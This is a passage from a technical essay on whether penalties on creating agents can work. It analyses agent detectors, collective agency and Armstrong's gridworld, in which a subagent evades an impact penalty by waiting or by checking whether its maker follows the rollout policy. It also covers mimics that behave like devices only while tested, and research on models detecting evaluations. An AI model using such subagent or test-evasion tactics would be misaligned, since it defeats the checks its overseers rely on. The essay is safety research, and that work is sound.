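This result depends on which devices the list includes. If it includes every computable device, "list, score and keep the best" is itself a short device, and even the complete loop may pass the test.

The causal detector tests for adaptation. Suppose the second loading bay floods, so that opening it now loses money. The generator still lists the same combinations, the formula still gives the same estimates, and the comparator still keeps the higher one. Neither the parts nor the loop as a whole adapts, and the loop keeps opening the flooded bay. Because the formula is frozen, the detector clears the whole loop as well as its parts, so testing the whole doesn't help in this case (the section on trained policies returns to this gap).

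### The actor and the critic

The loop would adapt if someone refitted the formula every night to the profits actually made. It would then resemble an actor-critic system.

Kenton and colleagues analyse an actor-critic system that makes a single decision. The actor takes an action A, which influences a state S, and the state determines a reward R. The critic supplies Q, a list of the predicted reward for each possible action, and Y is the prediction for the action taken. The actor's utility is Y, so it does best by taking the action with the highest predicted reward. The critic's utility is W = −(R − Y)², which is highest when the prediction matches the reward.

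Suppose the reward is 1 in a good state and 0 in a bad one, and the first action leads to the good state 30% of the time and the second 80%. An accurate critic lists 0.3 and 0.8, and the actor takes the second action. An experimenter then swaps the two percentages. If the critic's list stays fixed, the actor still takes the second action, because its utility depends only on the list. If the critic can adapt, its list becomes 0.8 and 0.3, and the actor switches to the first action. The actor responds to the state only through the critic, and the critic only makes predictions, but together they steer the state towards reward.

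Kenton and colleagues credit this example to Paul Christiano, who raised it privately in 2019 as a reason to doubt analyses of incentives based on causal diagrams. A modeller might reasonably, but mistakenly, draw the critic as the only agent, because the actor merely follows the list. The usual rule is that an agent has an incentive to control a variable only if that variable lies on a path from the agent's decision to its utility. In this diagram, the path from Q to W bypasses both S and R, so the rule implies that nothing is trying to influence the state or the reward, which is false.

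The causal algorithm avoids this mistake by finding two agents, with utilities Y and W. But the rule about incentives applies only to single agents, so the correct diagram doesn't reveal the joint influence on the state either. Kenton and colleagues get the expected answer from a coarser diagram that leaves out Q, Y and W and shows one agent choosing A to obtain R.

They gave no argument for simplifying the system in this way, but *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) supplies one. It treats a simple model as a valid abstraction of a detailed one if corresponding changes to the two models always produce corresponding results. In the detailed model, an accurate critic lists the expected reward of each action, and the actor takes the action with the higher one. In the simple model, a single agent compares the same two expected rewards directly. Both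 models therefore produce the same action whatever the probabilities, so the actor and critic together count as one agent that maximizes reward.

The proof assumes a critic that is right about both actions. The critic's utility doesn't guarantee this, because it penalizes errors only on the action taken. If the critic in the original example predicted 0.3 and 0.1, the actor would take the first action and the prediction for that action would be correct. Neither part could do better by changing alone, so the pair would be stuck with the worse action. Two parts can therefore form a reward maximizer together, but they don't always.

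A per-agent penalty would apply to the actor-critic system twice under one diagram and once under the other. If the designers exempted agents with harmless goals, the critic, whose goal is to predict accurately, and the actor, whose goal is to follow the predictions, would probably both be exempt, though their joint goal might not be harmless.

### What survives coarse-graining

Kenton expected merging variables to preserve the presence of agency but not the number of agents, and cited the actor-critic example for the latter. He also thought that merging could change which variables count as decisions and utilities. If he is right, designers could avoid some of the ambiguity by penalizing the presence of any agent instead of the number of agents. A plan that created a thousand agents would then be penalized no more than a plan that created one.

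An example from Jørgensen and colleagues gives some reason for doubt. Two agents share a utility, and each chooses 0 or 1. They get 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and nothing if they differ. If both are choosing 0, neither gains by switching alone, so they may stay there. A single agent controlling both choices and always taking the best option would choose 1 for both. Merging the pair into such an agent therefore gives wrong predictions, so the merged model isn't a valid abstraction.

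If each agent instead assumes that the other will respond to its choice, both choose 1 and the merged model is valid. Whether agency survives the merging therefore depends on how the members reason, even when they share a goal. A designer might miss agents that a finer model would reveal if they tested only the coarse model, or might miss the warehouse loop if they tested only the parts.

### Adding up the cost

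Another possible fix is to keep testing the parts separately but change how their scores combine into the detected-agent cost A. The table applies five rules to three invented plans. Each score is the detector's probability that a part is an agent.

| Rule for A | Ten connected parts at 0.2 | One agent at 0.9 | A thousand thermostats at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the parts above 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
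| Take the highest score | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Add the scores | 2.0 | 0.9 | 50 |
| Probability of at least one agent, treating parts as independent | 0.89 | 0.9 | almost 1 |
| Add only the amount by which each score exceeds 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 |

If the penalty counts only the parts that score above 0.5, the fragmented plan receives no penalty. Summing the scores gives it a penalty of 2.0, but gives a thousand thermostats a penalty of 50, so a plan to heat an office block would be penalized 25 times as much as the fragmented optimizer.

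If each of the thousand thermostats has a 5% chance of being an agent, the expected number of agents is correctly given as 50. But the 5% probably reflects doubt about whether thermostats in general are agents, in which case either all of them are or none are. The expected number is still 50, but the probability of at least one agent is 5%, not almost 100%. The fourth rule goes wrong because it assumes that whether one thermostat is an agent is independent of whether the others are.

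The last rule seems to handle all three plans well, but only because the cutoff of 0.1 happens to suit them. If a plan divided the same optimizer into twenty parts that scored 0.1 each, the penalty would be zero again.

A deeper problem with a plain sum is that it penalizes the fragmented plan only because of the detector's errors. If the ten parts are devices, a perfect detector scores each one 0, and the sum is 0. Improving the detector's accuracy on single parts would therefore lower the fragmented plan's penalty. All five rules also give the same penalty whether the ten parts work together or sit unconnected in ten different buildings. No rule for combining the scores can distinguish these cases, because the scores contain no information about how the parts are connected.

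### Testing groups of parts

The obvious response is to test groups of parts as well as single parts, but the number of groups doubles with each added part. Thirty parts form 2^30 groups, a little over a billion. At a thousand tests per second, testing them all would take about 12 days for each plan, and with forty parts it would take about 35 years. Even if the test wrongly flagged only one group in a million, a harmless plan with thirty parts would produce about a thousand false alarms.

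Designers could limit the test to small groups of parts. Thirty parts form 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, which is a manageable number to test, and the warehouse loop would be among them because it has three parts. But a plan could split the predictor into ten formulas, one for each setting, and a program that adds up their results, so that no group of three parts does the choosing.

They could also test only groups whose members communicate. If the thirty parts pass messages along a line, there are 465 such groups, but if 29 of them communicate through the thirtieth, a shared database, there are more than 500 million. This test could also miss parts that coordinate without sending messages. For example, a script that orders stock and a script that sets prices may both respond to what is on the shelves, and so to each other.

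Even a successful search would leave the problem of how to count the groups it flags. If three of the thirty parts form the loop, more than 134 million groups contain all three. Most of these would probably look like agents too, because adding a lamp to the loop doesn't stop it from choosing well. A penalty that added up the flagged groups would count the same loop millions of times. Penalizing only the smallest flagged group would fix this when the test gives a clear yes or no. With a graded score, the designers would have to decide how much of the optimizer a group can lack and still count.

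A group test would also flag many ordinary organizations. Jan Kulveit, in *Hierarchical Agency*, suggests treating a collective as an agent when this helps predict what it does. Corporations often meet that standard, and markets might too. Designers could exempt agents that would exist without the plan, but almost any plan for a warehouse changes the firm that runs it, so designers would have to decide whether a firm with new scheduling software is the old agent or a new one.

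Armstrong has proposed looking for importance that is spread over many parts, which might make it unnecessary to search for the right group. The section on costs that do not depend on recognizing an agent discusses this proposal.

### When a group counts as one agent

Philosophers have studied the same question for human groups. As Jørgensen and colleagues summarize Christian List and Philip Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011), a group can be an agent in its own right if it has states that represent the world, states that motivate it, and a capacity to process both. Its members need not share beliefs or desires. The warehouse loop arguably meets these conditions, since its formula represents the warehouse and its preference for higher estimates serves as its motive. But someone has to interpret the parts this way, so the penalty still has the problem of choosing a frame.

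Kulveit said he did not yet have a satisfactory account of what distinguishes a real "superagent" from a collection of agents. He wanted a mathematical theory in which the whole and its members are the same type of object, so that one could describe a conflict between a firm and its staff in the same terms as a conflict between two people. The framework of Jørgensen and colleagues has this feature, because its detailed and coarse models are both causal models and can both contain agents.

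They tried the framework in a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much pollution q to emit, and a citizen's utility is

U = a × q − b × q² − d × Q²

where Q is the pollution of all five countries together and a, b and d vary between citizens. The coarse model treats each country as a single agent with a utility of the same form. Jørgensen and colleagues changed the citizens' taste for pollution, as a tax or a campaign might, and trained a neural network to translate these changes into changes in the countries' utilities. They then tested how well the coarse model predicted pollution after 500 changes that the network had not seen, compared with a baseline that ignored the changes.

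The answer depended on the voting system. When each country chose the level with the greatest total utility for its citizens, the coarse model cut the prediction error by 95%. This was largely guaranteed, because adding up the citizens' utilities gives a utility of exactly the assumed form. Under median voting the error fell by 89%, which is more informative because nothing guaranteed the fit. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the coarse model did 9% worse than the baseline. That failure is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody could predict from the citizens' preferences alone which citizen would be chosen.

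The same citizens can thus act much like a single agent under one voting system and not under another. A sum of individual scores leaves out this difference. But the citizens are already agents, so the simulation doesn't show a collective agent emerging from devices.

Jørgensen and colleagues prove that if no part of a group ever changes its rule in response to changes elsewhere, the group is not an agent in the coarse model, provided three conditions hold. The coarse model must be a valid abstraction, every change in it must correspond to some change in the detailed system, and it must keep different inputs to the group distinct. The only exception is the trivial sense in which anything indifferent between all outcomes counts as an agent.

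Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that such theorems could provide assurance that a safety mechanism does not hide a collective agent. But the theorem is a problem for an agent-creation penalty because it covers systems like the warehouse loop, with its fixed formula. Regrouping the parts will not get the loop flagged, even though the loop applies 10 bits of selection every morning.

A reviewer of Kulveit's post proposed a much simpler test for groups, in which a choice has "intent" if some combination of beliefs and utilities would make it the single best choice. In the reviewer's example, two players each choose heads, tails or the flip of a fair coin, and both choose to flip. Each has intent individually, because flipping would be the best choice for a player who wanted to match or mismatch the other and expected the other's move to depend on its own. As a pair they have no intent, because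 flipping two coins averages over the four possible results, and the average can't be better than the best of the four. If both choose heads, the pair does have intent.

The reviewer called this model extremely simplistic, and it can't detect a fragmented optimizer. Whenever a group has intent in this sense, so does every member, because we can always describe a member as sharing the group's utility and expecting the others to play their part. The test can therefore identify agents that don't form a group agent, but it can't identify a group agent whose members all lack intent in this sense.

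### Measuring coordination without looking for agents

Another line of research measures synergy, which is information that a group carries together but none of its members carries alone. If two people each toss a fair coin, seeing one coin gives an observer no information about whether the two match, but seeing both settles it. The two coins therefore carry one bit of synergy about whether they match.

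Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, applied this to groups of language model agents. Each agent proposes a whole number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot communicate, do not know the size of their group, and learn only whether the total was too high or too low. Identical strategies fail. If ten agents all propose 11 for a target of 100, the total is too high, and if they all drop to 9, it is too low. Some agents must change their numbers while others keep theirs. In preliminary runs with groups of 3 to 15, each extra member lowered the odds of success by about 8%.

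The main experiments used groups of ten under three conditions. Some groups received only the rules. In others, each agent also had a persona with its own background and personality. In the third condition, the agents had personas and an instruction to think about what the others might do. One of Riedl's measures compares the group with its members:

S = I(V now; V next) − Σ I(X_k now; V next)

Here V is the group's error, X_k is agent k's guess, and I is the information one quantity gives about another. A positive S means the group's current error predicts its next error better than the agents' separate contributions can explain. A second measure tests each pair of agents for synergy, and a third tests how well groups of three predict the next error.

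*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) reports that the first two measures were significantly above zero. The measure for groups of three was indistinguishable from zero in the first two conditions and rose sharply when the agents had to think about one another. Synergy and shared information predicted success only in combination.

So a group can show synergy without working together towards a goal. Riedl found strong synergy even in the groups that had only the rules, though their members showed little coordinated alignment. A penalty on synergy would have applied to those groups as well as to the ones that worked together towards the target.

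One advantage of the method for detecting fragmented plans is that it also works on parts that aren't agents. Riedl and Rosas describe work by Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues on attention heads, the components of a language model that move information between words. Pairs of heads in the middle layers showed high synergy, while early and late layers mostly carried duplicated information. Untrained networks didn't have this pattern. Disabling the synergistic heads also harmed performance on complex tasks more than disabling other heads. This is good evidence that the heads together do something they can't do separately, but the measurement doesn't show whether the whole pursues a goal.

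As in a direct search for agents, the number of groups to measure grows very quickly with the number of parts. A full decomposition becomes intractable with six or more sources, so researchers examine pairs or triples, or use summary scores such as S. Duplication can hide synergy from S. If the group's current error gives 1 bit about its next error and each of three parts gives the same 0.2 bits, S is 0.4. Adding seven backup copies of those parts brings the total to ten and lowers S to −1.0, although the group works as before.

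None of these methods has started with separate parts that an agent test classifies as non-agents and detected an agent made of them. Any behavioural test that classifies a program as an agent has, in a sense, detected an agent made of devices, because no single instruction in the program pursues a goal. But in those cases the experimenter chose the program as the thing to test. To test a fragmented plan, the designers would first have to find the parts that belong together.

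## Subagents that behave like devices while they are tested

A disguised subagent can pass a detector's test because the test ends too early or its conditions differ from real ones. Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* gives the clearest worked example, a gridworld he designed to challenge penalties on power.

### A penalty on the maker's power

An AI, here called the maker, moves around a grid one square per turn. It gets a reward of 1 the first time any robot steps on a blue button. The maker can assemble three parts lying next to it into a second robot, the subagent, which can do everything the maker can. A reward that arrives after n turns is worth γ^n, where γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

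The penalty comes from attainable utility preservation, which penalizes an AI for changing how well it could achieve goals other than its own. Armstrong uses one such goal, getting a robot onto a red button. The maker starts eight turns from the button, so it could get a reward of γ^8, or about 0.43 if γ is 0.9. This number, V, measures the maker's power over the red button, and it counts even if the maker never goes there.

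Under the stepwise inaction baseline, the penalty depends on the difference between V after the maker's latest action and what V would have been if the maker had done nothing that turn. A step towards the red button raises V from 0.43 to 0.48 and incurs a penalty of 0.05. Doing nothing for a turn incurs no penalty, whatever else happens in the grid. Once the subagent is running, the maker can stand still indefinitely without being penalised, so the penalty can only discourage the maker from building the subagent.

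### A subagent that waits

The maker assembles the subagent without legs, programs it to do nothing for its first two turns and then do whatever the maker wanted, and attaches the legs last. At every stage, the maker's fastest way to get the red button pressed is still to walk there itself, and the walk is as long as before. V is therefore 0.43 whether the maker has just fitted a part or stood idle, so the penalty is zero.

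A fixed pause of two turns may not always be enough. On an eight-turn walk, the subagent could block the maker's path on the third turn, and V would reflect that. Armstrong's more general design covers this case by having the subagent help or hinder the maker just enough to keep V the same if the maker heads for the red button. Once the maker is clearly not heading there, the subagent can do anything.

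A commenter suspected that this kind of design was circular, because the subagent's behaviour depends on which action is best for the maker, and that depends on what the subagent will do. Armstrong replied that a simple rule would avoid the problem, such as having the subagent get out of the way if the maker starts moving.

### A subagent that watches its maker

Designers can extend the comparison further ahead with a rollout. They compare V along two imagined futures, one where the maker takes its latest action and one where it does nothing instead. In both, the maker then follows the same fixed policy, π0, for a number of turns. A long enough rollout would cover the period after a short pause.

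Armstrong's second subagent gets around this by checking what the maker does. While the maker follows π0, the subagent preserves the maker's ability to reach the red button. If the maker departs from π0, the subagent is free to do anything.

The rollout assumes that the maker follows π0 in both futures, so the subagent protects V in both and the measured difference is zero. In reality, the maker stands still. On the first turn when π0 would have moved the maker, the subagent can tell that it isn't in one of the rollout's futures, and it stops protecting V.

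The disguise fails if π0 is the policy of doing nothing. The maker then does what the rollout assumes, so the subagent never sees a departure and has to protect V permanently. The same happens if the rollout uses the maker's actual policy. The disguise works only if the subagent can observe some difference between the test and reality.

### Where restrictions remain

The plain inaction baseline compares V with the value it would have if the maker had done nothing from the start, which here is always γ^8. Standing still no longer resets the comparison, and the subagent has less freedom.

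If designers penalize only increases in V, the maker must stay at least eight squares from the red button and take a winding corridor that reaches the blue button in 28 turns. A subagent can go straight there in nine turns, passing right beside the red button. V does not rise, because it measures how soon the maker could get the red button pressed, and the maker is still eight turns away. With γ at 0.9, the long route is worth about 0.05 and the direct one 0.39, not counting the time spent building the subagent. Building it is worthwhile if it takes fewer than 19 turns.

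But the penalty still limits what the subagent can do. If the red button lay in the short corridor, the subagent couldn't walk across it, because the maker could then get the button pressed just by waiting, and V would rise towards 1. The subagent also can't be obedient, because if it would turn south on command as it passed the red button, the maker could have the button pressed in one turn, and V would rise to 0.9. So the maker has to give up some control over the subagent to avoid the penalty. Armstrong's summary is that the subagent merely must not press the red button, but the maker must not even gain the power to press it.

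Penalties on losing power are harder to evade. In one variant, the only legs available are the maker's own. If the maker gives them to an independent subagent, the maker can no longer reach the red button, so V falls to zero and the maker incurs the penalty. It can avoid this only by building a subagent that would still obey its orders.

Armstrong compared three impact measures under the plain inaction baseline:

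| Measure | What it penalizes | Can the maker build a subagent without a penalty? | Does the subagent neutralize the penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty billion questions | Changes to a long list of facts about the world | Yes | No |
| Relative reachability | Losing the ability to reach many states of the world | Yes | No |
| Attainable utility | Changes in the maker's power to achieve other goals | Probably | Mostly |

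He judged that a subagent neutralizes all three under the stepwise baseline. The entries are his judgements from toy worlds and some mathematics, and nobody has measured them in a trained system. "Probably" reflects how many conditions a subagent would have to satisfy if the penalty covered many goals at once. But the maker would then incur some penalty for almost any useful action, so the subagent only has to reduce the total.

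Armstrong also showed that the maker can sometimes do without a subagent. If it disables its ability to turn while walking, it can take the short corridor past the red button, because it can no longer turn towards the button. An agent-creation penalty would not apply to this plan, since the maker has created nothing.

### What carries over to a penalty on agents

Armstrong's penalty measures power and doesn't test for agency, so his subagent can plan openly from its first turn as long as V stays the same. The zero penalties therefore don't show that a detector would misclassify the subagent as a device. An agent-creation penalty could be stricter about such planning.

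The weakness in timing does carry over. If designers apply the behavioural detector during the waiting subagent's first two turns, they see it do nothing twice, which matches "always do nothing", about as simple a rule as a device can follow. The causal detector does no better in that window, because the subagent stands still wherever the experimenter moves the blue button.

The weakness in assumptions also carries over, because designers must assume something about the orders, the staff and the original AI to forecast what a plan will produce. These assumptions play the role of π0. The scheduling box in the warehouse exploits them by starting to plan only when real orders arrive, just as the second subagent exploits the rollout.

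To repair Armstrong's penalty by counting the subagent's power along with the maker's, designers would have to identify the subagent and decide what it "could" do. A subagent beside the red button could press it on the next turn. But Armstrong points out that the subagent might be a brainless machine that only goes straight, or even a rolling boulder. Asking what would happen if the boulder decided to turn south makes no sense, because its momentum determines its path. The subagent's program determines its path just as completely, so he asks how the two differ.

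Kenton and colleagues define an agent as something that would have taken a different path if its moves had had different consequences. This definition distinguishes a planner from a boulder. But a subagent would not count as an agent if its maker had done all the planning and hardwired its route.

### Why behaviour alone cannot expose a perfect mimic

Armstrong's examples illustrate a general limit. Here, a mimic is a subagent that behaves exactly like some device in every situation a test can produce, but pursues a goal in other situations. In any situation a test can produce, the mimic and the device give each possible output with the same probability.

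1. The tester chooses the first input before seeing any output, so the choice doesn't depend on which system is being tested.
2. Both systems respond to that input with the same probabilities.
3. The tester may choose the second input in light of the first response. Since the two systems produce each response equally often, they also receive each second input equally often.
4. Repeating steps 2 and 3 shows that every complete record of the test is equally probable for both systems.
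5. The detector's verdict depends only on the record, and perhaps on some random numbers of its own. It therefore flags the mimic exactly as often as it flags the device.

A detector tuned to wrongly flag this device 1% of the time will miss the mimic 99% of the time. A cleverer statistical method can't help, because the proof covers every method that uses only the record.

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves a conditional version of this for tests of AI alignment. The result applies when the evaluator observes only a limited set of situations and some system that behaves the same way in all of them would behave differently elsewhere. The system only needs to respond to something that happens to be more common in tests, so it doesn't need any concept of a test. Selection among plans could produce such a system without anyone intending it.

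One of Santos-Grueiro's examples is a grid with a bridge over lava. All 1,000 test layouts have blue guardrails beside the bridge, but only half of the real ones do. A robot that avoids lava and a robot that follows guardrails behave identically in all 1,000 tests, and testing another million layouts with guardrails wouldn't distinguish them.

Santos-Grueiro also fine-tuned a small language model, using only ordinary supervised training, to comply when prompts explicitly signalled an evaluation and to diverge in equivalent contexts without the signal. The experiment shows that such a system can exist, but not how often one would arise by chance.

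### A detector that allows for mimics

Designers could at least include mimics among the possibilities that the detector considers. In this invented example, the designers add mimics as a third explanation, alongside devices and agents, to Orseau and colleagues' formula. They start with probabilities of 0.50 that the system is a device, 0.49 that it is a plain agent and 0.01 that it is a mimic. During a test, each step is device-like with probability 0.9 for a device or a mimic and 0.3 for a plain agent. Suppose every step is device-like.

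| Steps observed | Device | Plain agent | Mimic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 49% | 1% |
| 1 | 74.3% | 24.3% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 97.7% | 0.4% | 1.95% |
| 20 | 98.0% | About 3 in 10 billion | 1.96% |

Each step divides the odds of a plain agent against a device by three, so after 20 steps the plain agent is almost ruled out. The mimic's probability has nearly doubled by then, because it gains a share of the probability the plain agent lost. The odds of a device against a mimic stay at the 50 to 1 the designers set, however many steps the test runs.

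Allowing for mimics keeps the penalty for detected agents from falling to almost zero, but the penalty of about 0.02 also applies to every real device that passes the test, so a plain sum would again penalize a plan for installing many thermostats. The 0.02 comes entirely from the designers' initial guess of a 1% chance of a mimic. If they had guessed 10% for a mimic, 50% for a device and 40% for a plain agent, the chance of a mimic after the test would have been 17%.

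The mimic is easy to recognize once it stops behaving like a device, but that evidence comes too late to affect the plan's score. If it then behaves like the plain agent, it takes an agent-like step with probability 0.7, compared with 0.1 for a device, so each agent-like step multiplies the odds that it is an agent by seven. Three in a row would raise the probability that it is an agent from 2% to 87%.

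### Longer tests

Running the test for longer helps against a subagent that merely waits, because delay reduces the value of its reward. With γ at 0.9, a pause of two turns reduces that value by 19%, and a pause of 20 turns reduces it by 88%. In the corridor example, if building the subagent takes ten turns, waiting another nine removes its whole advantage over the winding route. A long test can therefore lower the ranking of such plans even if it never exposes one of them.

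It also helps against imperfect mimics. Suppose a mimic takes device-like steps with probability 0.85 instead of 0.9. If the odds start at 50 to 1 against it being a mimic, they would on average become even after about 320 steps.

Neither benefit applies to a good mimic that responds to conditions instead of counting turns. The scheduling box can start planning as soon as a real order arrives, so it loses nothing by passing a test that lasts a year. As with the guardrails, more testing of the same kind adds no information about it.

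### Tests that resemble real use

Designers could instead vary the tests at random and make them hard to distinguish from real use. Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on how differently a system can then behave:

difference ≤ √(2 × I)

The difference is the largest gap between any behaviour's probability in tests and its probability in real use. I is the information, in nats, that the system's observations give about whether it is in a test or in real use, if both are equally likely beforehand. If I is 0.005, no behaviour can be more than 10 percentage points more common in real use than in tests. If I is zero, the system must behave the same way in both, as Armstrong's second subagent must when the maker's actual actions match those in the rollout.

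A small difference can still matter if a single act can do the damage. Suppose a mimic starts to pursue its goal when it sees a certain kind of order, which arrives on one real day in 1,000 and never in tests. I is then only about 0.00035, and the formula allows a difference of up to 2.6 percentage points, well above the mimic's 0.1. Even if designers could replay random real days perfectly, they would need to test about 3,000 of them for a 95% chance of including such an order.

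Perfect replays are also hard to produce for a plan that nobody has carried out. A simulation of the warehouse will differ from the future warehouse in many ways, and a capable subagent would need to notice only one difference to tell the two apart.

Current language models can often tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to classify transcripts. Given a random test and a random real conversation, the models rated the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time. However, asking may itself arouse suspicion, the models may not answer honestly, and public transcripts may not resemble any company's real traffic. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a study in which six models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of comparable real ones. They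 respected warnings less often in the tests, so noticing a test didn't make them look safer, though the matching of cases was approximate. By contrast, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found that one model's rate of cheating in one environment fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt said it was part of a benchmark. The previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

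### Models that expect a change

The behavioural detector can already allow for changes of goal, as it did for the path that switched balloons. Orseau and colleagues used a "switching prior", under which an agent changes its goal at step t with probability 1/(t + 1). This reduces accuracy only slightly if no switch occurs. The detector still needed some evidence after each switch, and it identified the green balloon as the triangle's goal with certainty only once the triangle had passed the entrance to the middle corridor.

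In their model, an agent switches between goals, whereas a mimic switches from acting as a device to pursuing a goal. One could extend the model so that a device turns into an agent at step t with the same probability as a goal switch, 1/(t + 1). In this hypothetical extension, a change at step 100 has prior odds of 100 to 1 against it, and three agent-like steps in a row would outweigh those odds if each favored an agent by seven to one.

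Before the change, though, the extended model makes the same forecast for every system that has behaved like a device. After 20 device-like steps, it gives a thermostat and a mimic the same 50% probability of becoming an agent within the next 21 steps. Designers could use the model to monitor a warehouse that is already running, and switch off the scheduling box soon after it began to plan. But the model can't help the penalty rank the plans, because none of the systems has changed yet.

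### Looking inside

The indistinguishability proof covers only detectors that use behaviour, so designers could inspect the system itself. Anyone who read the program of Armstrong's first subagent would see the instruction to wait and the code that runs afterwards. A mimic needs some machinery to pursue its goal, and that machinery doesn't run during the test. Designers could look for parts that the device-like behaviour doesn't need, or remove every part that never ran. Removing unused parts would also remove legitimate parts that handle rare events, such as a fire in the warehouse. If the plan is to hire a contractor, designers have no program to read yet.

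Trained neural networks have no such readable instructions, but researchers can look for signs of test recognition by applying a linear probe, a simple classifier, to their internal activity. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that such probes can separate test prompts from deployment prompts, although nobody had explicitly trained the models to make the distinction. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports the same for all six models tested, with a success rate above 70% at the best layer when the probe compared one prompt of each kind.

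These probes show that a model represents the difference, but the evidence on whether models act on it is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews earlier work in which editing a model's written reasoning to add or remove remarks about being tested changed how often the model took covert actions. In a separate study of reasoning models with public weights, the same kind of edit had at most small effects on their answers.

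Reading a model's written reasoning can't reliably replace probing. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a model that was trained not to mention that it was being tested but could still infer this from cues in the prompt almost as well as the original model.

For an agent-creation penalty, a probe would have to find a dormant goal, which is harder than finding a representation of being tested. Santos-Grueiro considers it an open problem to show that an internal feature reflects how a system will behave in general, not only under test conditions. Designers would have to check any promising feature on known mimics, and so far researchers have built most of those on purpose.

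## Trained policies and other optimizers that the definitions count as devices

A mimic passes a test because the test never includes the conditions under which the mimic pursues its goal. A trained network that runs the warehouse openly, and the same way every day of the test, can also pass because of how the causal detector defines an agent.

### The thermostat and the frozen policy

Kenton and colleagues explain this with a thermostat. Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches the heater on when the room is too cold, which makes the room colder. It isn't an agent by their definition, because its rule stays the same when the effect of its output changes. But if its designers had known about the rewiring, they would have given it the opposite rule. The thermostat and the process that created it therefore adapt as a combined system, and that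 system counts as an agent.

The same goes for most policies that come from reinforcement learning, in which a training program adjusts a policy to earn more reward. The policy stops changing once training ends, so if its actions began to have different effects, only retraining would change it. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent, but say that the trained policy alone generally isn't one.

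The causal test checks whether a system's policy responds to a change, so the result depends on when the experimenter makes that change. A change made before the system settles on its policy can shape the policy. A frozen policy was settled during training, so later changes to its surroundings cannot alter it.

In the warehouse, a plan might train a scheduler on simulated orders, freeze it and delete the training program. If price cuts then began to drive customers away, the scheduler would keep cutting prices, much as the three-part loop kept opening its flooded bay. The detector would therefore classify the scheduler as a device, even if it had steered profits well until then.

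### One network, two verdicts

The behavioural detector would probably flag the same scheduler. The two detectors would disagree in the same way about AlphaGo's policy network, which is easier to describe by its goal than by its weights. Orseau and colleagues note that the network is entirely reactive and can play go at a high level without tree search, which explores possible sequences of moves.

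If the rules of go changed so that the player with less territory won, the frozen network would keep surrounding territory and lose, so the causal detector would class it as a device. Under the ordinary rules, the behavioural detector would class it as an agent on very little evidence. If each new position offers 200 legal moves, a device mixture made of lookup tables gives each move a probability of 1/200, while a goal-based explanation might give the best move a probability of 1/2. Each best move the network plays then multiplies the odds in favour of an agent by 100, and ten in a row multiply them by 10^20. However, the detector needs a strong go player of its own to identify the best moves.

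The behavioural verdict seems to suit a penalty better, because a frozen optimizer can do a lot of harm in the world it was trained for, even though it may fail badly when the world changes.

### The fixed cost of calling an agent a device

The behavioural verdict on AlphaGo is also uncertain, because it depends on which devices the detector includes. If it includes every computable device and weights them by length alone, the general program for simulating agents is among them, and its presence limits how strongly the evidence can favour an agent.

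Let c be that program's length in bits and ℓ(u) the length of a goal u. The program followed by the goal is a device of length c + ℓ(u) that behaves exactly like the agent. If goals have weights 2^−ℓ(u), adding up these devices gives a lower limit on the device mixture:

M_d ≥ Σ_u 2^−(c + ℓ(u)) × π_u = 2^−c × M_g

With equal priors, the odds in favour of an agent can therefore never exceed 2^c to 1. The value of c doesn't depend on the goal or on how long the detector runs, so at some point further evidence stops helping.

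If c is 10, the limit is 1,024 to 1, which is good enough for a penalty. But c depends on the programming language in which the detector measures length. In a language with a built-in command for planning, c might be a single bit, and then no behaviour could raise the probability of an agent above two thirds.

Counting a device's computing time as well as its description length loosens the limit. In one common form of this measure, each doubling of the running time adds one bit, so planning for a trillion steps adds about 40 bits to a device's total but not to an agent's. A frozen network benefits little if running time is left out, because it runs quickly and its bits come mainly from its very long description.

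### Counting the maker

Designers could repair the causal detector by treating the creation process as part of the system, so that the frozen scheduler and its training program together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues favour this approach for detecting goal-directed behaviour. They admit that it may seem inconvenient, but they consider it an insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

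By Everitt's reasoning about inherited agency, every thermostat and every spinal reflex would also count as an agent. This is a bigger problem for a penalty on creating agents, because the AI that wrote a plan is the maker of everything in it. The AI would have put a shelf somewhere else if the shelf had blocked a door. If the system's boundary includes the AI, even the shelf is part of a system that adapts, and the penalty would apply to every plan.

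A narrower rule would count only creation processes that the plan starts. It would cover the scheduler's training run and exempt a thermostat bought from a shop. But it would also exempt a scheduler bought already trained, and any strategy that the AI works out in advance and writes into a fixed program.

Everitt's unfinished idea of "proper agents" would exclude inherited agency. In the discussion under Kenton and colleagues' forum post, he suggested that humans are proper agents because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, and that ants probably aren't quite proper agents. The idea would exempt thermostats and reflexes, as a usable penalty must, but it would also exempt the frozen scheduler unless the scheduler could adapt without retraining.

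Some frozen systems can adapt to such a change. Many thermostats have a switch for heating or cooling, and flipping it adapts the thermostat to the rewired heater. A language model that reads a message about the rewiring may also reverse its instructions, even though its weights stay the same. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) describes this as adaptation without retraining, where the policy receives information about the change as an extra input.

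Whether that makes the system a proper agent depends on where one draws the line between a rule and its inputs. One could say that the thermostat has changed its rule or that it has followed one fixed rule with two inputs. It might be more useful to measure the range of changes a system can handle, which is one for the switch and a great many for a person.

### What a policy that generalizes must contain

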